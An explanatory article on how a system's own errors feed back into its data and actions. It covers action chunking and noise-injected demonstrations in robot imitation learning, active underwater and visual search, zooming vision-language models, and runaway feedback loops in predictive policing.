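In action chunking, the policy plans several actions from one observation, and the robot carries them out before it takes another observation. The robot ignores new information in the meantime, which may be risky but can help if the policy reacts badly to that information.

Suppose that each replanning multiplies a deviation by 1.5, and the stable arm then reduces it to 0.9 times its size at each step. With replanning at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 per step. With chunks of eight actions, it shrinks to 1.5 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.65, times its size per chunk.

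| Actions per chunk | Gain per chunk | Deviation after 40 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | about 163,000 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 49 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

Chunking, in which a policy executes several actions before replanning, slows recovery if the policy already corrects its errors. If each replanning halves the deviation and the arm itself multiplies deviations by 0.9 per step, chunks of eight leave 22 percent of a deviation after eight steps, while replanning at every step leaves 0.2 percent. In an unstable arm that multiplies deviations by 1.1 per step, chunking can make errors grow. The same policy multiplies a deviation by 0.55 per step when it replans at every step, but by 1.07 per chunk when it uses chunks of eight.

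*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. If the chunks are long enough, the policy's total error when it runs the arm is at most a constant times its error on the expert's recordings, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the arm's stability and how sharply the policy reacts. The proof assumes that the learned policy would stabilise its own implicit model of the arm, but this model need not be accurate.

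Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only sets a target position for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on such an arm in Tool Hang, a simulated task. They trained policies on 100 runs of a deterministic expert and gave them the full simulation state, so that missing information could not explain the results. Success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action did not give the same benefit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a stabilising low-level controller, chunking made performance much worse.

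### When the robot forgets what it was doing

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that compounding errors explain only part of the benefit of long action chunks. It points out that most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while people who demonstrate a task remember what they have already done. For example, a person might pause for a second before picking up a table leg. A policy that sees two frames cannot tell how long the pause has lasted, so it may keep waiting. A long chunk gets the robot past the pause because it also includes the movement that follows.

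They tested this on four simulated tasks, with policies that saw two frames, predicted 15 actions and executed a chunk of 1 to 15 of them before looking again. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with chunks of intermediate length. Policies trained on programs whose actions depended only on what the policy could see did best when they looked again after every action or nearly every action. To isolate the cause of this difference, the researchers added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program for a furniture assembly task. Policies trained on the modified program did best with intermediate chunks. With short chunks, the robot often hovered over a table leg and repeated its approach without ever grasping it.

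The effect of compounding errors depended on the amount of data. With 100 demonstrations from the program without added hesitation, chunks of four worked best, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' explanation. With 200 or more, they no longer had an advantage.

Zeng and colleagues also tried HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the expert takes over only when the robot is failing. Three rounds, each with 40 corrections, fixed missed insertions but did not stop the idle or repetitive behaviour of policies trained on the hesitant program. The corrections contained the same hesitations, so they may even have reinforced this behaviour.

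This comparison of the two explanations comes from a single simulated task. Zhang and colleagues' Tool Hang policies had at most 100 demonstrations, so both groups may be right about the amounts of data they studied. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because the Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. Keeping only its successful runs could make its actions appear to depend on information the policy lacks.

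Their alternative to long chunks is a longer context. In the furniture task, with 1,000 demonstrations from the hesitant program, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2 percent success. The best two-frame policy reached 90.6 percent, with chunks of six. The difference was larger on two real tasks for a two-armed robot, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag:

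| Frames seen | Actions per chunk | Success with pill | Success with paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the best pill result runs from 70 to 97 percent. Both tasks show the same pattern, though. A robot that looks often can stop tipping as soon as one pill falls, but it needs enough memory to continue what it was doing. Performance fell again with 12 frames, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data that longer contexts require.

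### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Another approach is to make the expert demonstrate recoveries. In *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), software adds random disturbances to a person's commands during a demonstration. The person has to correct for them, so the recordings show how to return to the right path. Unlike DAgger, DART doesn't require the robot to act on a half-trained policy.

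DART adjusts the noise to resemble the robot's likely errors. After each batch of demonstrations, developers train a policy and measure how its commands differ from the person's in the recorded situations. The noise in the next batch has the same pattern as these differences, scaled to a guess of the final policy's total error.

In a simulated walking task with a humanoid robot, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward during training by only 5 percent, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80 percent less than the expert. In a physical test, four people taught a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object, and DART improved performance by 62 percent on average over behavior cloning. Laskey and colleagues note that noise offers no advantage if the policy can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Their analysis also assumes that the noise does not change how the expert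 demonstrates, which may not be true of people.

Zhang and colleagues found that a simpler version, with noise of a fixed strength and a single round of data collection, can be enough. The noise enters through the robot's commands, as a policy's errors do, so it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest and the policy most needs examples.

The recordings must contain the commands the expert intended, without the noise. In HalfCheetah, adding noise of about 0.4 to commands between −1 and 1 improved performance when the recordings kept the intended commands, but training on the noisy commands led to very poor performance. Some runs should also have no noise, because noise can shift the robot's average path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs would have too little data from the normal path.

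Zhang and colleagues prove that when a policy is trained on an equal mix of clean and disturbed runs, its total error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, provided the system and policies are smooth and the noise is not too large. This holds even if the robot is unstable without the expert, a case in which the error from learning on ordinary recordings can grow exponentially. In their simulations, the method performed about as well as DAgger and DART. They caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

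### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

Noise only imitates a policy's errors, whereas on-policy data contains the errors it actually makes. But an expert's corrections may cover only a narrow path back. Wang and Kantor (2026) combine the two approaches in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*. They first collect corrections with HG-DAgger. Software then creates extra starting positions around each correction and calculates a smooth movement from each position back to the expert's path.

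Wang and Kantor use the policy itself to set the size of the noise. Theirs is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. They compare its predicted actions with the expert's, then let it partly control simulated runs and measure how far it drifts. Estimating the drift takes computing time but no further work from the expert.

The experiments tested the method on a two-dimensional, three-joint arm moving around obstacles and on a simulated industrial arm reaching for a lever in a cramped engine room. A planning program served as the expert, and every policy started from 500 demonstrations.

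| Task | Cloning only | With corrections | With corrections and calibrated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat arm, 1 round | 68.0% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| Flat arm, 5 rounds | 68.0% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| Engine lever, 1 round | 58.0% | 57.4% | 68.8% |
| Engine lever, 2 rounds | 58.0% | 58.1% | 63.4% |

On the flat arm, calibrated noise added an average of 2.8 percentage points over five rounds and matched the best fixed noise level without a search for it. The best fixed level fell as the policy improved, and strong noise that helped in the first round hurt by the fourth. The engine results are less certain, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points for the policies trained on corrections. Corrections alone did not help in the engine because most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little time to intervene.

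### Catching failures while the robot runs

A monitor can bring in a human before the robot acts. In Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues' *ASKDAGGER* (2025), a robot chooses among ready-made skills, such as picking up an object at a particular point. If its uncertainty about a choice is above a threshold, it shows the plan to a human teacher. The teacher can approve the plan, supply the right one, or relabel the plan as the answer to a different instruction. If the robot plans to pick up a red block when asked for a blue one, the teacher can relabel the plan as a correct training example for "pick up the red block". Approved plans also become training data, so the teacher doesn't have to demonstrate them.

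The threshold determines how many failures the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose 20 of 100 plans would fail. A monitor that flags 90 percent of bad plans and lets through 80 percent of good ones would stop 18 failures and raise 16 false alarms. The teacher would have to review 34 plans, and two failures would still get through. ASKDAGGER lets the user set a target for the share of bad plans flagged, the share of good plans let through, or the overall success rate, and adjusts the threshold to meet that target as the robot learns.

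This adjustment could itself be based on incomplete evidence, because the teacher normally judges only the plans that the robot flags. Mistakes the robot makes confidently would not count towards the estimated failure rate. Luijkx and colleagues also have the robot ask about some plans at random, which gives the teacher a chance to find such mistakes.

Other monitors check the movement itself. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a harness, software that connects OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the tools and observations it uses to control simulated robots. Before each motion, the simulation pauses and the model receives a preview of the path, with warnings about nearby obstacles. The model also sets tolerances for the gripper's position and angle at the end of each stage. If the gripper misses a tolerance, the harness stops the robot before the next stage and returns the measured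 deviation with new camera images. The model then plans a recovery from the current scene, since a failed grasp may already have moved the object.

Without such checks, a model that sends one movement at a time may detect an error only in the next image, after the arm has moved. If the model instead writes a program to control the robot, the program can finish normally even if the gripper missed the object.

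On the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 57.7 percent of episodes with Auriga and 22.5 percent with the benchmark's standard harness. In a smaller test, it succeeded 76.2 percent of the time when it could move objects directly, without the arm. This suggests that most failures with the standard harness came from carrying out movements badly rather than choosing the wrong ones. With Auriga, the model succeeded 59.2 percent of the time in this test, but at a higher reasoning effort than with the standard harness.

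The checks probably account for only part of the improvement, because Auriga also has better 3D measurements and finer control of the arms. During development, its benchmark score rose from 21.5 to 64.0 out of 100. Only 3.5 points of that rise, from 49.9 to 53.4, came with the two versions that added recovery from failed movements, stage tolerances and obstacle checks.

Position checks also depend on the model's estimate of where objects are. If its estimate of a cup's position is off by five centimetres, the arm can reach the planned point within tolerance and still miss the cup. Auriga also checks how far the gripper has closed, which can show that it is empty.

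## Cameras and searchers that choose where to look next

Cars and robot arms get new images as a by-product of moving, but an active vision system moves, zooms or crops partly to get a more useful view. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bases this distinction on the reason for the movement. A camera is active if it chooses its route to see behind an obstacle, but not if it follows a fixed route, however many views it collects.

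When a system chooses where to look next, a wrong label can determine where its camera points, as when the camera followed a husky instead of a wolf. An underwater vehicle that mistakes a rock for a bottle may use up its battery inspecting the rock while the real bottle lies elsewhere.

### One cycle of an underwater search

Rete, Boros and Buşoniu (2026), in *Active Mapping of Underwater Litter Using Camera-Sonar Fusion*, describe a simulated vehicle that searches for litter with a camera and a sonar. It has a map of the seafloor, divided into cubes with 20-centimetre sides, but does not know which cubes contain litter. It repeats four steps:

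1. For each cube, it stores its current estimate b of the probability that the cube contains litter. With no information, b is 0.5.
2. It scores every candidate position and heading by adding up points for the cubes it would see from there. Each cube contributes its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at b = 0.5. Cubes with b between 0.7 and 0.95, which probably contain litter but need confirmation, contribute 5 extra points.
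3. It moves to the view with the highest score.
4. It updates b with Bayes' rule for the cubes it has seen. For this it uses tables of how often each sensor detects a real object, and how often it raises a false alarm, at each distance and angle.

Step 4 can introduce an error. Suppose the detector reports an object in 80 percent of frames that contain one and 20 percent of frames that don't. A single false alarm then raises the estimated probability that an empty cube contains an object from 0.5 to 0.8. This makes the cube worth 5.5 points instead of 0.7, so ten such cubes attract the vehicle as strongly as about 80 unexplored ones.

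Whether the error lasts depends on what the vehicle sees next. One empty frame brings b back to 0.5, and the bonus disappears. Two more false alarms raise b to 0.98. The vehicle treats anything above 0.95 as confirmed, so it then has little reason to check again. Missed objects can also become permanent errors. Three empty frames in a row lower b from 0.5 to about 0.015, which makes the cube worth only 0.08 points, so the vehicle is unlikely to come back.

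The update also treats each frame as independent evidence, although the camera takes 15 frames per second. A rock that looks like a bottle in one frame will probably look like one in the next two, so within a fifth of a second the vehicle could calculate a probability close to 1 that the rock is a bottle.

The active vehicle found all 11 objects in a test scene within 27 metres of travel. A vehicle on a fixed back-and-forth route had found four by then and needed 110 metres to find the rest. An object counted as found once b passed 0.95 somewhere inside it. This measure does not count empty cubes that pass the same threshold, so the result shows that active search was faster, but not whether it produced more false reports.

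### A search that starts in the wrong place

A searcher recovers from a wrong first impression faster when it gives more weight to finding nothing. Suppose a target is in either region A or region B. A first glance gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of A, but the target is in B. The searcher always looks next at the region it considers more likely. Its detector sometimes misses a target but never raises a false alarm.

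A look at A always finds nothing if the target is in B, but if the target is in A, it finds nothing only when the detector misses. Each empty look at A therefore multiplies the odds for A by the miss rate. If a searcher assumes a miss rate of 20 percent, its odds for A fall from 19 to 3.8 and then to 0.76, so it considers B more likely after two empty looks. If it assumes a miss rate of 90 percent, the odds after n empty looks are 19 × 0.9ⁿ, and it doesn't consider B more likely until the 28th.

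Now give the searcher a budget of ten looks, and let the true miss rate be 20 percent:

| Assumed miss rate | Empty looks at A before it tries B | Looks at B within the budget | Chance of finding the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 99.8% |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 99.2% |
| 70% | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 90% | 28 | 0 | 0% |

The searcher in the last row looks at A ten times, finds nothing, and still finishes with odds of 6.6 to 1 for A, or 87 percent. It gives each empty look too little weight, so it never gets to B in its ten looks and gathers no evidence from there. With 30 looks it would have reached B.

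Assuming too few misses is also a mistake, though a less serious one here. Suppose the target is in A and the detector misses it 90 percent of the time. A searcher that uses the correct miss rate spends all ten looks on A and finds the target with 65 percent probability. One that assumes a 20 percent miss rate keeps switching between the regions, looks at A only six times, and finds the target with 47 percent probability.

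The example assumes that each look has an independent chance of detecting the target. If a rock hides the target from one side, looking ten times from that side is no more useful than looking once. The example also leaves out false alarms. *Towards Real-Time Search Planning in Subsea Environments* (2017) points out that the extensive literature on search theory seldom addresses them.

### Vehicles that follow the wrong lead

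*Autonomous Search for Sparsely Distributed Visual Phenomena through Environmental Context Modeling* (Chen, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) tested a coral search on about 4,000 real images from two reef sites, each 20 metres square. A simulated vehicle received the images taken at each place it reached. At every step, it moved to the neighbouring cell that scored highest for the target coral and its surrounding habitat.

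At the site where the target coral grew mostly on one side, the vehicle found 75 percent of it in the time a full sweep took to find 10 percent. At the other site, where the coral was more spread out, the vehicle was faster at first, but the full sweep found more in the end. Chen and colleagues explain that high-scoring places nearby can easily divert a vehicle that plans only one step ahead. A patch of real coral, as well as a false detection, can keep the vehicle from reaching a better patch.

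*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a surface vehicle that collects floating bottles. In field runs, errors in estimating positions could make the vehicle briefly switch goals and leave its path. Its perception module had no memory, so it could lose track of other bottles when the vehicle turned towards one and they went out of view. In the runs that used its own camera, the vehicle still collected every bottle autonomously, except one per run that was out of bounds.

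False alarms can also trigger steering commands. In tests described in *Use of a low-cost forward-looking sonar for collision avoidance in small AUVs* (2023), a more sensitive sonar setting picked up boat noise, which the software treated as obstacles. The comparison of settings reprocessed recorded sonar data, so it shows which commands the noise would trigger, but not where the vehicle would have gone or what it would have detected next.

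None of these results shows false detections repeatedly diverting a vehicle during a survey. Reviews can make such a process sound better established than it is. Li and colleagues list points where the loop can fail: a system may misjudge what evidence it needs, choose an unsuitable action, wrongly estimate the value of a view, or be unable to carry out the movement. The list doesn't quantify how much a failure at one point increases later errors. Researchers could measure this by planting one false detection in a simulated survey and comparing the vehicle's path with its path in an otherwise identical run.

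### Trackers that set their own search window

A visual tracker follows an object through a video by drawing a box around it in each frame. To save computing time, the tracker may search only a window around its last box. If that box is wrong, the next window is in the wrong place too.

Suppose the window reaches 50 pixels in each direction from the centre of the last box, and the target moves 10 pixels per frame. As the target passes a stationary lookalike, the tracker switches to the lookalike. For the next five frames, the target's centre is still within the window, so the tracker could switch back. From the sixth frame on, the target's centre is outside the window, and the tracker can only choose among the wrong objects.

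A tracker that has started following a lookalike could recover by searching the whole image again, unless it has also changed its record of what the target looks like. If each new bounding box contributes 10 percent to the updated record, the lookalike accounts for more than half of it after seven frames. The tracker may then select the lookalike even when both objects are in view.

*An Autonomous Sea Turtle Robot that Follows Marine Animals* (2026) reports failures of a tracker called CUTIE, which was otherwise very robust. When the target was next to a mirror-like surface, CUTIE could confuse it with its reflection, which looks the same and moves with it. In dark or distant areas, CUTIE lost the target and tracking ended. A switch to the reflection is harder to notice than a lost target, because the tracker still reports a box in every frame.

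A camera can avoid losing its target to a badly placed window by also keeping a wide view. In *Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception*, Xiao, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use a 200-megapixel sensor that cannot send all its pixels at video speed. For every frame, the camera captures a low-resolution image of the whole scene, in which the software finds bounding boxes around objects. The software uses an object's past boxes to predict where it will be next, and reads out only a small window there at full resolution. The system can therefore still detect an object outside that window and place the next window on it, if the object is large enough to detect at low resolution. In simulations, the whole system performed better than other ways of using the same bandwidth.

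### Language models that zoom

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also have to choose between a wide view and a sharp one. Most of them convert an image of any size into a fixed number of tokens, the units the model processes. A small boat in a huge satellite photo may disappear in this step. Cropping to a smaller area restores the detail but hides everything outside that area.

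Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, treat zooming as sequential experimental design, in which each crop is like an experiment chosen for how much it is likely to reveal. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the best crop is the one with the highest value of

(probability that the crop contains the target) × (probability that the crop is sharp enough)

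For example, a wide crop might contain the target with probability 0.9 but be sharp enough with probability 0.3, for a combined probability of 0.27. A medium crop with 0.6 and 0.7 gives 0.42, and a tight one with 0.2 and 0.95 gives 0.19, so the medium crop is the best choice. If it is sharp and shows nothing relevant, the target's probability should shift to the rest of the image.

Their program, FOVEA, approximates this without calculating a probability map. The model proposes a crop, and FOVEA adds a larger and a smaller version of it. For each of the three crops, FOVEA asks the model three times whether the crop contains enough information to answer the question. It uses the crop with the most "yes" answers. A look-ahead variant of FOVEA instead rates each crop by how useful the model's next crop would be.

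Liu and colleagues tested several versions with the model Qwen3-VL-30B on 150 questions about satellite and aerial images:

| How the crop is chosen | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own proposal | 45.1% | 46,500 | 300 |
| Best of three sizes | 47.6% | 301,900 | 3,100 |
| Repeated small adjustments | 51.4% | 359,300 | 4,000 |
| Look-ahead | 54.7% | 441,400 | 17,500 |

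Look-ahead gained 9.6 percentage points but used about 55 times as many output tokens. When a person drew the crops, the model answered 68 percent correctly, so better searching could not have fixed every error. On a broader set of benchmarks, where searching matters less, choosing among three sizes raised the average score from 75.1 to 77.7 percent.

Some searches fail before the first zoom because the target is invisible in the full image. The model proposes a crop somewhere else, and FOVEA only tries variations of that crop. Liu and colleagues call this a cold start. In other searches, the model uses up its turns (at most ten) on distractors. Asked to find the largest football field, it zoomed in on smaller fields one after another and ran out of turns before it reached the right one. In a search for a clock tower, the version without look-ahead kept zooming in on the wrong object, a dark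 vertical shape on a pier, and had no way to go back and try the other buildings.

Liu and colleagues measured the cold-start problem by comparing one starting crop with nine on 50 questions. With one, the model got 25 questions wrong, and in all 25 the right region was never among the candidates. With nine, this happened only seven times. But the number of correct answers rose only from 25 to 27, because in 13 cases the model chose a relevant crop and still answered incorrectly, and in three it did not choose the right region even though it was available.

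### The ActiveVision exam

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models go back to an image as they reason. Its ActiveVision benchmark, published in July 2026, has 17 tasks with five images each. Some tasks require scanning the whole image, such as counting the separate fields in an aerial photo. Others involve following a rope through its crossings or comparing small details in different places. The shapes and routes are random, which makes it hard to describe an image once in words and then work from the description.

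Three people solved 96.1 percent of the items on average, in about half a minute each. The models did much worse, even when they could write and run their own image-processing code:

| Model | Without tools | With its own code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

These scores may not reflect what newer models can do.

More reasoning helped little. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from the lowest to the highest setting cost almost a hundred times as much per item and increased its score from 2.4 to 10.6 percent. No model completed a whole route correctly when it had to list what it passed along the way. The models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, so their errors did not build up slowly, as a small steering error might.

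Without tools, a model receives the image once and cannot zoom in, so some failures may come from detail lost before it began to reason. The agents that write code can crop and enlarge the image, but they often miss errors in their own programs. In one maze, an agent's program treated a shadowed hedge as a path. The agent then drew the resulting route over the image and accepted it, even though the route visibly went through the hedge.

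People also miss things both when they don't look at them and when they do. Zhang and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays in which readers never looked directly at about 30 percent of the nodules they missed. They looked at the rest but failed to recognise or report them.

### How a searcher can correct itself

The search example suggests measuring how often a detector misses real targets and raises false alarms, and using those rates in every update. Liu and colleagues' data provide these rates for FOVEA. The model said it could answer the question for 63 percent of crops that contained the relevant region and 19 percent of those that didn't. Each "no" therefore multiplies the odds that a region is the relevant one by 0.37/0.81, or about 0.46, and four would bring odds of 19 to 1 below even. The four answers would have to come from different views, because the scores varied so much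 between crops that repeated answers about the same crop cannot have been independent.

Vision-language models can update their estimate of a target's location after looking in the wrong place, at least in simple cases. Liu and colleagues asked a model how likely the target was to be in each part of an image, then showed it a sharp crop of an irrelevant area. The model's probability for that area fell almost to zero, and its probability for the target's true location rose. The researchers chose the crop, so the test does not show whether a model would update the same way after choosing several crops itself. FOVEA's instructions also tell the model never to conclude that an object is missing just because a detection tool found nothing. This protects the model against the tool's misses, but an agent that gave no weight to empty results would never leave region A.

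In one example from *Unsupervised Active Visual Search with Monte Carlo planning under Uncertain Detections* (2023), a good update helped an indoor robot recover from a false positive. The robot kept exploring, and as its search elsewhere failed, it raised the probability that the object was in the unexplored part of the room. It eventually found the object.

Looking again from another angle also helps. In *Learning Which Side to Scan* (2024), sonar surveys that passed each object only once were the fastest, but the lack of a second view made them inaccurate. A method that chose its extra views carefully was more accurate than the alternatives. One of these came close, with 90.9 percent accuracy, but needed more than twice as many views.

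A second detection is weaker evidence if it shares the cause of the first. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a contest in which robots searched underground for objects and gas. Two robots reported gas in almost the same place, which made their human supervisor more confident. The supervisor adjusted the location and submitted it again, but neither robot's detection scored. The robots had probably detected a nearby source of carbon dioxide that the contest had not planted. The supervisor did not catch the error because they saw the same misleading readings.

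Planning further ahead helps only if the plan reaches beyond the present area. *Hierarchical Multi-Modal Planning for Fixed-Altitude Sparse Target Search and Sampling* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two simulated vehicles searching for coral. The first used look-ahead planning but had only half a second to compute each step, so it could not plan far. The second also kept a rough map of the whole site and gave extra value to areas it had little information about. After 500 seconds at a difficult site, the first vehicle was ahead, with 433 corals to 393. By 2,500 seconds it had stalled at 76 percent of the corals and was crossing areas it had already searched, while the second had reached 91 percent. A coral counted only once a vehicle had passed directly over it, so a false detection at a distance could waste time but not inflate the total.

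A searcher also has to decide when to stop. In *Act, Sense, Act*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to predict whether it has seen enough to move on, for example from looking for an object to picking it up. If this prediction is wrong, the robot may stop searching too early. Its memory covers only the last five seconds, so on a longer search it could forget where it has looked.

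When the budget is fixed, a simple safeguard is to save one look for the less likely region. In the search example, the searcher that assumes a 90 percent miss rate could look at A nine times and use its tenth look on B. If the target is in B and the true miss rate is 20 percent, this raises the chance of success from zero to 80 percent. If the target is in A and the true miss rate is 90 percent, giving up the tenth look at A lowers the chance of success from 65 to 61 percent.

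## Predictive policing and the records patrols create

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crime is most likely, and police departments send patrols there. Officers then record some crimes that nobody would otherwise have reported, and these records go into the next forecast. Records can influence where police patrol for years, and researchers can prove that errors become permanent in a simple model of this loop.

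### Drug patrols in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. PredPol was then one of the largest vendors of predictive policing software in the United States. To check the forecasts against an estimate of drug use that didn't depend on where police had been, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents matching the city's demographics.

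By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

PredPol's algorithm comes from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It divides the city into squares and estimates the crime rate in each one at time t as

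λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier recorded crimes there. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, half of it is gone after a week. The formula doesn't use race, but it doesn't use the number of police visits either, so it cannot distinguish a square with more crime from one with more patrols.

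Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

In that test the forecasts did not affect the records, so there was no loop. Lum and Isaac then added one by increasing the number of recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and the others grew larger than it was without the extra records. The 20 percent was an assumption, and it limited the loop because no square could have more than 1.2 times its original number of recorded crimes.

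### Drawing the next patrol from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, removed that limit and reduced the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. Their model uses an urn of coloured balls:

1. Red balls stand for crimes on record in district A, and black balls for crimes on record in district B.
2. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back.
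3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

The goal is for each district to get a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in either district. If it is in A, the urn then has two red balls and one black, so the second recorded crime is in A with probability 2/3. The chance that both are in A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are in B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one in each.

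After any number of recorded crimes, every possible split between the districts is equally likely. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A and B each have a 10 percent chance of ending up with more than 90 percent of patrols for good, so this happens to one of the two identical districts in one case out of five.

The loop gain here is 1. If A has 70 percent of the balls today, its expected share after the next recorded crime is still 70 percent, so an early imbalance due to chance neither grows nor shrinks on average. Each new ball changes the share less than the one before, so the share settles.

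A longer initial record reduces the role of luck but preserves any bias it contains. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, A's share ends up between 50 and 70 percent in about 95 percent of cases, even though the correct share is half. The officer still visits B and finds crime on the same fraction of visits there as in A. The department could discover its mistake by dividing crimes by visits, but the urn contains no count of visits.

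### When one district has slightly more crime

If the crime rate is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B should get 52.4 percent of patrols. But Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100 percent with certainty from any starting mix that includes at least one ball of each colour.

This happens because B's share of new records is always larger than its current share of patrols. If B gets 60 percent of patrols, it produces an average of 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 new records a day, compared with 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 for A. B therefore accounts for 62.3 percent of new records, which raises its share of patrols and, in turn, its share of later records. As visits to A become rare, missing evidence from A also contributes to the error.

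The proof concerns the limit, which the urn can approach extremely slowly. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and grows at its average rates, B reaches 90 percent of patrols only after more than a trillion recorded crimes. With crime rates of 10 and 20 percent, this takes about 4,400 recorded crimes. For districts with nearly equal rates, the bias already in the records is therefore a more practical concern than the runaway effect.

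Forgetting old records can speed up the loop, because each new ball changes the share more when the urn holds fewer balls. PredPol uses a limited window of past data, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which every ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. They used Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime, which gave starting counts of 609 and 379. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7 percent of patrols to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share sent there moved towards 100 percent.

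### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by adding a second draw. When the officer finds a crime, the department draws another ball and adds the new record only if this ball is a different colour from the first. The department therefore leaves out a larger share of the crimes discovered in districts that police visit more often.

Suppose A has 90 percent of the balls and the two districts both have a crime rate of λ. The expected number of new balls per day is

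- for A, 0.9 × λ × 0.1 = 0.09λ
- for B, 0.1 × λ × 0.9 = 0.09λ

Both products contain both patrol shares, so the comparison depends only on the crime rates. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, new balls are added in the ratio 10 to 11, and B's share approaches the correct 52.4 percent from any starting point. If the districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with 90 red and 10 black balls, A's share falls to about 70 percent after 100 additions and to 54 percent after 900.

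At a 90–10 split, this method leaves out 82 percent of the crimes that patrols find. The department could instead keep every record and weight it by one divided by the probability that its district was patrolled, so that a crime found in A would count 1.1 times and one found in B ten times. However, a few crimes found in a rarely patrolled district can then change the estimate substantially. Recommenders can reweight clicks by exposure in the same way.

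Both versions require every district to have some chance of a patrol, but PredPol's software picks a fixed number of top-scoring squares for each shift. A square that is never picked produces no discovered crimes to reweight. To meet this requirement, a department would have to send some patrols to other squares at random.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to PredPol's algorithm, again with two districts and with patrols assigned at random in proportion to predicted crime. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the unmodified algorithm's forecasts varied widely and did not settle at the correct rates. With the filter, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct rates. The filter changes only the algorithm's input data, so a department could use it without access to the vendor's code.

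### Crimes that residents report

Much of what police record comes from residents' calls, which arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn with a weight r, and give crimes found by patrols a weight of 1 − r. If p is B's long-run share of patrols, B's new records are proportional to

λ_B × (r + (1 − r)p)

and A's to the same expression with λ_A and 1 − p. The share settles where B's fraction of new records equals p. Solving for p gives:

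| Weight on residents' reports | B's share of patrols, crime rates 10% and 11% | First district's share, two Oakland districts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 97% |
| 10% | 62% | 78% |
| 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 100% (correct share) | 52% | 57% |

Even a small weight on residents' reports prevents the complete takeover, because A keeps producing records even when no patrols go there. Some error remains unless patrol discoveries have no weight or the department corrects for them. In the corrected version, the second draw applies only to crimes that patrols find, and residents' reports count in full.

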